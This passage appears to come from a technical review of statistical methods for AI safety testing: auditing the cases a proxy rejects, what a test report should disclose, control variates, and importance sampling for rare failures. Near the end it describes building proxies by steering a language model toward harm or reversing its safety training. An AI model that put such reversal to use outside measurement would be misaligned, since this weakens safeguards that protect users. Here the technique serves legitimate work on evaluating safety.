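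Statistical theory suggests sampling each case with probability proportional to the uncertainty about its outcome. If 4% of the near misses and 0.1% of the others fail, a quarter of the audit should go to the near misses. Ameur and colleagues combine this rule with a minimum chance of selection for every case, and estimate the uncertainties from a random pilot sample. In their simulations, sampling every case at the same rate gave estimates with only about 8% more variance than the best possible allocation, so a simple random audit may do nearly as well. The advantage of sampling uncertain cases more heavily could be larger where failures are rare and concentrated.

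The tester should choose the size of the audit in advance, because standard 95% intervals are unreliable when the tester stops as soon as the result looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases each and recalculated the interval after every case. The interval contained the true value at every step in only 53.5% of the audits. Their alternative method achieved this in 99.5% of the audits, but its intervals were wider.

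Even a perfect audit covers only the cases in the pool. If an adaptive search on the proxy generated the pool, whole kinds of failure may be missing from it. The tester can reserve some target runs for cases chosen without the proxy, such as random samples from real use, user reports, or a separate search on the target. These runs also give early warning when the proxy stops being useful.

### What to report

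Reports on AI tests often leave out details that readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared it with three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found that they included many of the details inconsistently and a few not at all. For a proxy search, readers also need to see how many cases went through each stage. The invented search might produce a summary like this:

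| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| **Systems** | Version and date of the proxy and the target, sampling settings, safeguards |
| **Screened and flagged** | 100,000 screened, 5,000 flagged, duplicates already removed |
| **Replayed on the target** | 5,000 cases, one run each |
| **Confirmed** | 1,000 failures in 80 groups, all read by a person |
| **Repeats** | 10 new runs of one case per group, with the failure rate for each |
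| **Adapted** | 50 cases that had passed, up to 20 runs each, results listed separately |
| **Audited** | 300 of 95,000 rejected cases, chosen at random, no failures, at most about 950 missed |
| **Chosen without the proxy** | 500 target runs, results listed separately |
| **Judge** | Model, instructions, and error rates on labeled target answers |
| **Total cost** | 860,000, including 100,000 for proxy runs |

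Screening and a single replay would have come to 600,000, so the repeats, adaptation, audit and reserved runs add 43%. This doesn't include the time people spend reading transcripts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether the results are raw or corrected for judge error, and how many labeled examples the correction used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends disclosing whether the tested version differs from the released one, and whether any earlier tests went unreported. Disclosing earlier tests matters a great deal for failure searches, because a developer who runs ten searches and publishes only the one that found nothing gives a false picture, even if every number in the report is correct.

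If no failures are confirmed, the target may be safe on the flagged cases, but the cause could also be a poor proxy, too few repeats, wording that needed adapting, or a judge that missed the failures. Including a few cases that the target is known to fail on would at least show whether the set-up can detect a failure.

Suppose the target had passed all 5,000 flagged cases and all 300 audited ones. If the tester had drawn those 5,300 cases at random from the whole pool, the 95% upper bound would be about 57 failures per 100,000 cases. But the proxy picked 5,000 of them, and those results are almost no evidence about the cases it rejected. With only the 300 audited cases to go on, the 95,000 rejected cases could still contain about 950 failures. The tester can report that the target passed every flagged case once, under the recorded settings, and that an audit of 300 others found no failures,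 but these results don't justify telling users that the target fails on fewer than one case in a thousand.

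## Estimating how often the target fails

After a search, a developer may also want to tell users how often the target fails. The share of searched cases that failed doesn't measure this, because the tester was looking for cases likely to fail. To estimate the rate, the tester needs a random sample of the cases that the target will handle in use.

Plain sampling means running the target on such a sample and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. If the target fails on 2% of cases, 4,900 runs give a standard error (the typical random error) of 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of the rate. If it fails on one case in 10,000, the same relative precision takes about a million runs. A proxy can reduce the number of runs needed by correcting the target's average or by helping to choose which cases the target runs.

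### Correcting the average with control variates

To use the proxy as a control variate, the tester runs both systems on a random sample of cases, then runs the proxy alone on many more cases from the same source:

estimate = (target's failure rate on the paired runs) + β × (proxy's flag rate on many runs − proxy's flag rate on the paired runs)

The invented proxy from the pilot example flags 5% of cases and catches half the failures of a target that fails on 2%. Suppose that in 1,000 paired runs the target fails on 24 cases and the proxy flags 60 (6%), while the proxy flags 5% of 50,000 other cases. The paired sample seems slightly harder than usual, so the target's 2.4% failure rate there is probably too high. With β = 0.19, the estimate becomes 2.4% + 0.19 × (5% − 6%), or about 2.2%.

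The proxy flags two and a half times as many cases as the target fails on, but this bias affects both of the proxy's averages equally, so the expected difference between them is zero. For any fixed β, the correction therefore doesn't change the estimate on average. The bias cancels only if both sets of cases come from the same source. If the extra cases were harder and the proxy flagged 8% of them, the correction would add about 0.6 points to the estimate on average, and running more of them wouldn't reduce this error.

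To find the best β, let F be the target's result on a case (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) and G the proxy's. If the tester has run the proxy so often that its overall flag rate is practically exact, the variance per paired case is

Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)

The variance of F − βG is smallest when β = Cov(F, G) / Var(G). The minimum is (1 − ρ²) Var(F), where ρ is the correlation between F and G. For pass/fail results, the best β is the failure rate among flagged cases minus the failure rate among rejected ones, which here is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

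Setting β to 1 simplifies the estimate to the proxy's flag rate plus the average difference between the systems, but in this example it would make the variance 2.5 times as large as that of plain sampling with the same number of target runs. Calculating β from the same paired runs as the estimate introduces a small, usually negligible bias. If the sample contains only a few failures, a tester could take β from an earlier pilot instead.

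### When the proxy is worth its cost

With N target runs and M proxy runs, including the paired ones, the variance of the estimate is

Var(F) × [(1 − ρ²)/N + ρ²/M]

More proxy runs reduce only the second term. If a proxy run costs c and a target run costs C, the best split of a fixed budget gives this variance, as a fraction of what plain sampling would give for the same money:

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c/C)]²

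This is the one-proxy case of a formula for *multi-fidelity Monte Carlo* in the review by Chaudhuri and Willcox. With a proxy that costs 1% as much as the target, it gives:

| Correlation ρ | Variance compared with plain sampling | Proxy runs per target run |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 0.28 | 21 |
| **0.5** | 0.84 | 6 |
| **0.295** | 0.97 | 3 |
| **0.15** | 1.01 | 1.5 |

At a correlation of 0.15, the tester would do better to spend the whole budget on the target.

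The row with a correlation of 0.295 describes the invented proxy. The two systems fail at rates of 2% and 5%, and they fail together on 1% of cases, so the covariance is 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.009. Dividing by the product of the two standard deviations, √(0.0196 × 0.0475), gives 0.295. The same proxy cut the cost of finding a failure more than eightfold, but it reduces the variance of the estimated failure rate by only 3%.

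This is because ρ² is roughly recall times precision when failures and flags are both rare. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, close to the exact 0.087. A precision of 20% is acceptable for a search but a serious weakness for estimating a rate, because a flag is then a poor guide to whether that particular case fails.

When the correlation ρ is low, a control variate helps only if the proxy uses less than about ρ²/4 of the target's compute. That threshold is slightly over 2% in this example, compared with 45% for a search. A proxy that uses a tenth of the target's compute would therefore be worth using to find these failures, but not to estimate their rate.

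When failures are common, a world model can help more with estimating the failure rate than with finding failures. The published figures from Zhang and colleagues' 600 robot trials imply a correlation of about 0.76 between the world model's outcomes and the real ones. Ignoring the compute needed to run the world model, using it as a control variate would cut the variance of the estimate by up to 57%, whereas screening with it would cut the number of real trials needed per failure found by only 39%.

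Several proxies can do better than one. Suppose one has a correlation of 0.9 with the target and costs 10% as much, and another has a correlation of 0.6 and costs 0.1% as much. Used alone, they would reduce the variance to 0.52 and 0.67 of plain sampling. With both, the full formula gives

[√(1 − 0.81) + √(0.1 × (0.81 − 0.36)) + √(0.001 × 0.36)]² = 0.44

The second proxy is useful because it is so cheap that the tester can run it on far more cases.

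A failure rate also counts a light bump and a fatal crash equally. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe an alternative, *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average severity of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Control variates work for estimating this too, but the proxy must track how severe the worst cases are, not just which cases fail.

### Savings in driving and robotics

Real driving data gave some of the largest savings. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated a car's average distance from the nearest vehicle and its average distance from the center of the lane. It paired 138 real intersection scenes and 75 real curvy-road scenes with simulated reconstructions, and added 781 intersection scenes and 423 curvy-road scenes that ran only in the simulator.

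The correlations were above 0.9, and the variance fell by 69.5% to 82.9%. In the best case, plain sampling would have needed 807 real scenes to match the precision achieved with 138. The correlation in that case was 0.995, so nearly all the remaining variance came from the limited number of simulated scenes.

These are averages of distances, not failure rates, and a simulator could reproduce ordinary distances while getting the rare collisions wrong. A test by the same team on the nuPlan driving simulator is more relevant because one of its measures was how often the car came within one second of a collision. At intersections, the correlation on this measure between a simpler simulation with fixed traffic and the full one with responsive traffic was only 0.43. With the team's 565 paired and 1,320 extra runs, the variance formula implies a reduction of about 13%.

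Luo and colleagues raised the correlation by training a small neural network to predict the target's result from the proxy's measurements and features of the scene. For the two intersection measures they highlight, the largest reduction in variance rose from 22% to 35%. The network can be trained on other kinds of scene, so training needn't use any of the paired runs set aside for the estimate.

A walking robot was much harder to predict. The correlation between its speed errors in simulation and in reality was 0.07, and the control variate reduced the variance by 0.3%. A trained predictor raised the correlation to 0.62, but it used 50 of the 200 paired runs for training, and the final variance was only about 6% lower than with plain sampling. The paper equates this improvement with running 38% more real tests, but by its own variances the figure is about 6%.

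*Prediction-powered inference* applies the same kind of correction to a model's predictions. For example, astronomers can label a small sample of galaxy images by hand and use a computer vision model's labels for the rest. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the formula for estimating a language model's failure rate from human labels on a small set of outputs and an automated judge's labels on both that set and a larger one. This formula is the control-variate estimate, with β renamed λ.

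In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up and places objects. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and used 60 paired trials for each estimate.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy trained on one task** | 0.72 | Over 25% |
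| **General policy, four positions** | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| **General policy, three easier positions** | −0.05 | None |

Leaving out the fourth position, which was difficult both in simulation and in reality, removed the general policy's correlation entirely. The simulator was therefore of little use for predicting how the robot's performance varied among the easier positions. A tester could probably have got much of the benefit without simulation by treating the difficult position as a separate group.

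At a correlation of 0.72, the best β could in theory have saved nearly half the trials. Badithela and colleagues saved less, probably because their method fixes β at 1 and uses confidence intervals that are guaranteed to hold even for small samples. The usual control-variate intervals lack this guarantee, and in a test between two simulators, they contained the true average less often as the team added more proxy runs. The variance used in those intervals is estimated from a small number of paired runs, so it can be too low.

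Another weakness is that most of the extra simulated objects came from a public collection, while the paired ones were copies of real objects in the laboratory. The team removed extra objects with no counterpart among the real ones, but if the rest were easier or harder on average than the paired ones, the simulator's bias would not fully cancel.

### Savings on human judgments of language models

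For language models, human judgments are often the expensive part of evaluation. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimates how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, using an automated judge's preferences as the control variate. If the judge costs almost nothing, the share of human labels saved is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's preferences and people's.

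On Chatbot Arena, a public set of human comparisons, using GPT-4 as the judge saved 12.2% of the human labels on average. A judge with 8 billion parameters saved 8.3%, or 24.8% after it was trained on people's earlier judgments of other models. These savings correspond to correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.5. Both judges gave badly wrong win rates when used alone, but the correction made the bias negligible.

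The same method can reduce the use of an expensive automated judge. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference, adding a judge with 2 billion parameters reduced the number of GPT-4 calls needed by 22.8% on Chatbot Arena and 14.6% on another benchmark. All these savings are for estimating win rates. Similar savings would be harder to achieve for rare failures, because a judge's false alarms would lower the correlation much more.

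When a new round of testing has no expert labels, *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's error rates from earlier rounds and uses them to correct the new ratings. This is riskier than a control variate, because the result will be biased if those error rates have changed. With a control variate, a tester who has a new version of the target needs new results from it but can safely reuse an old coefficient β, since a poor choice of β only makes the estimate less precise.

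### Letting the proxy choose the sample

Control variates work best when the proxy tracks the target across all cases. If failures occur in a small region, Chaudhuri and Willcox recommend *importance sampling*. The tester runs the target more often on cases that are likely to fail, then gives each result this weight:

weight = (how often the case occurs in use) / (how often the tester samples it)

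If the tester samples cases flagged by the proxy at ten times their natural frequency, each failure among them counts a tenth as much in the estimate. The tester uses the proxy only to choose which cases to sample, then runs them on the target to see which ones fail, so the proxy's mistakes make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

This holds only if every case that occurs in use and on which the target can fail has some chance of being sampled, which is called the *support condition*. If the tester in the example runs only flagged cases, the estimate settles at 1% instead of 2%, and more runs narrow the error bars without correcting the estimate.

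Sampling the rejected cases too rarely is almost as bad. Suppose 990 of 1,000 target runs go to flagged cases and 10 to rejected ones. About nine times in ten, none of those 10 cases will fail and the estimate will be about 1%. Otherwise, a single failure will count as a tenth of all rejected cases, and the estimate will jump to about 10.5%. The average over many such tests is still 2%, but almost no test comes close to it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*.

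The perfect rule would sample only the target's failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in use. Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that a single run would then give the exact failure rate. Nobody can use this rule, because calculating its weights requires already knowing the failure rate. They also warn that a poor sampling rule can be worse than plain sampling.

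### Sampling flagged and rejected cases separately

*Stratified sampling*, which the stratified audit applied to rejected cases, is a simple form of the same idea. With flagged and rejected cases as the two groups, the estimate is:

failure rate = 0.05 × (rate among flagged cases) + 0.95 × (rate among rejected cases)

The best split gives each group a share of the target runs proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For the invented proxy, this product is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 for flagged cases and 0.95 × 0.102 = 0.097 for rejected ones. About 17% of the runs should go to flagged cases, over three times their natural share. This cuts the variance by about 30% compared with plain sampling, or about 25% if the proxy runs count toward the budget. Sampling the two groups in their natural proportions would cut it by only 9%, the same as a control variate whose proxy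 runs don't count toward the budget.

Cases the proxy doesn't flag account for 83% of the remaining variance, so the failures it misses are the main obstacle to reducing variance further. Raising recall from 50% to 90% with precision unchanged would increase the variance reduction from 30% to 68%, whereas raising precision from 20% to 100% with recall unchanged would increase it to only 50%. The 68% and 50% figures exclude the compute used to run the proxy.

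A split of runs between flagged and rejected cases that works well for a search can give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate. In the confirmation example, the tester ran the target on 5,000 flagged cases and audited 300 rejected ones. If the proxy's recall were 50%, combining those results would give an estimate with more than eight times the variance of one from 5,300 random cases. A tester who knows in advance that someone will need a rate should devote a far larger share of the runs to rejected cases.

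### Keeping every case within reach

With a severity score from the proxy, the tester can vary the sampling rate gradually instead of using two groups. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, multiply each case's natural frequency by

exp(−ℓ × tanh(h))

where h is the proxy's safety margin, which is negative for a failure. The function tanh squeezes the margin into a range from −1 to 1, so no case has a sampling rate of zero. With ℓ = 1, the tester samples clear proxy failures about 7 times as heavily as clear passes, relative to their natural frequencies, and with ℓ = 2 about 55 times. A larger ℓ puts more trust in the proxy and gives a higher weight to any failure it misses.

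Another safeguard, *defensive sampling*, draws a fixed share of the sample from the natural distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. Renganathan and Booth also mix in the natural distribution, and they point out that an earlier method without this step can miss isolated groups of failures if its first runs aren't varied enough. The mixture gives such a group a chance of being sampled, but a short test could still miss a small one.

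### Importance sampling for language models

The sampling rule can also come from the target's own failures, without a proxy. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small language models on school math problems whose names and numbers could be swapped. They asked each question several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong.

Failures often clustered on a few inputs. For one problem about colored balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The method samples problems, raises the probability of the names and numbers that appear in failures, and repeats. It then estimates the failure rate with importance weights and defensive sampling.

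This method needed up to 156 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get a confidence interval of the same width. In most cases it needed less than half as many samples, but in a few it needed almost as many. The largest reduction was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, when a vote among 16 answers decided the output. With a vote among four, the reduction on that problem almost disappeared. Larger votes remove random mistakes and leave the ones tied to particular inputs, which are easier to target.

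Savings will probably be smaller in most safety tests. The problems in this study had a few slots with known values, while a dangerous request can take almost any wording. Kim and colleagues also reported savings for the best combination of settings in each case, which a tester wouldn't know in advance. They expect little benefit when failures are spread widely, or when the tester uses a single sampled answer instead of a majority vote.

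Importance sampling can also be applied to a model's answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a version of the model steered toward harm as the proxy, and weights each answer using its probability under both models. Usually, 1,000 weighted answers from the proxy gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary answers from the original model.

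In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make a proxy by reversing the effect of safety training. At each word, they shift the trained model's probabilities back toward those of the original model, and then past them. In their main example, Qwen3-8B had been trained to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs of the trained model would usually show no failures, but a strongly shifted version failed in 124 of 1,024 runs.

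Two methods estimate the trained model's failure rate from a batch of answers sampled from an altered version of it. One is importance sampling, which weights each failing answer by its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the altered one. The other extrapolates, assuming that each step back toward the trained model multiplies the failure rate by about the same factor. It calculates that factor from how the probabilities of the sampled failures change with the size of the alteration.

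Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured directly, including some for failures as rare as about one in 100,000. Each estimate used up to about 1,000 labeled answers, plus a preliminary scan that needed little computation and no labels. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of answers.

Importance sampling was more accurate for short pieces of code, where the failure took only one form. In longer functions, failures took several forms that the altered model didn't always reproduce, and importance sampling estimates were sometimes far from the true rate. Extrapolation avoided those large errors, but it depends heavily on the estimated factor. In the main example, the altered version was 5.5 steps from the trained model, so a 20% error in the per-step factor would change the final estimate about 2.7-fold. The method also requires both versions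 of the model and their full word probabilities, which outside testers of a closed model rarely have.
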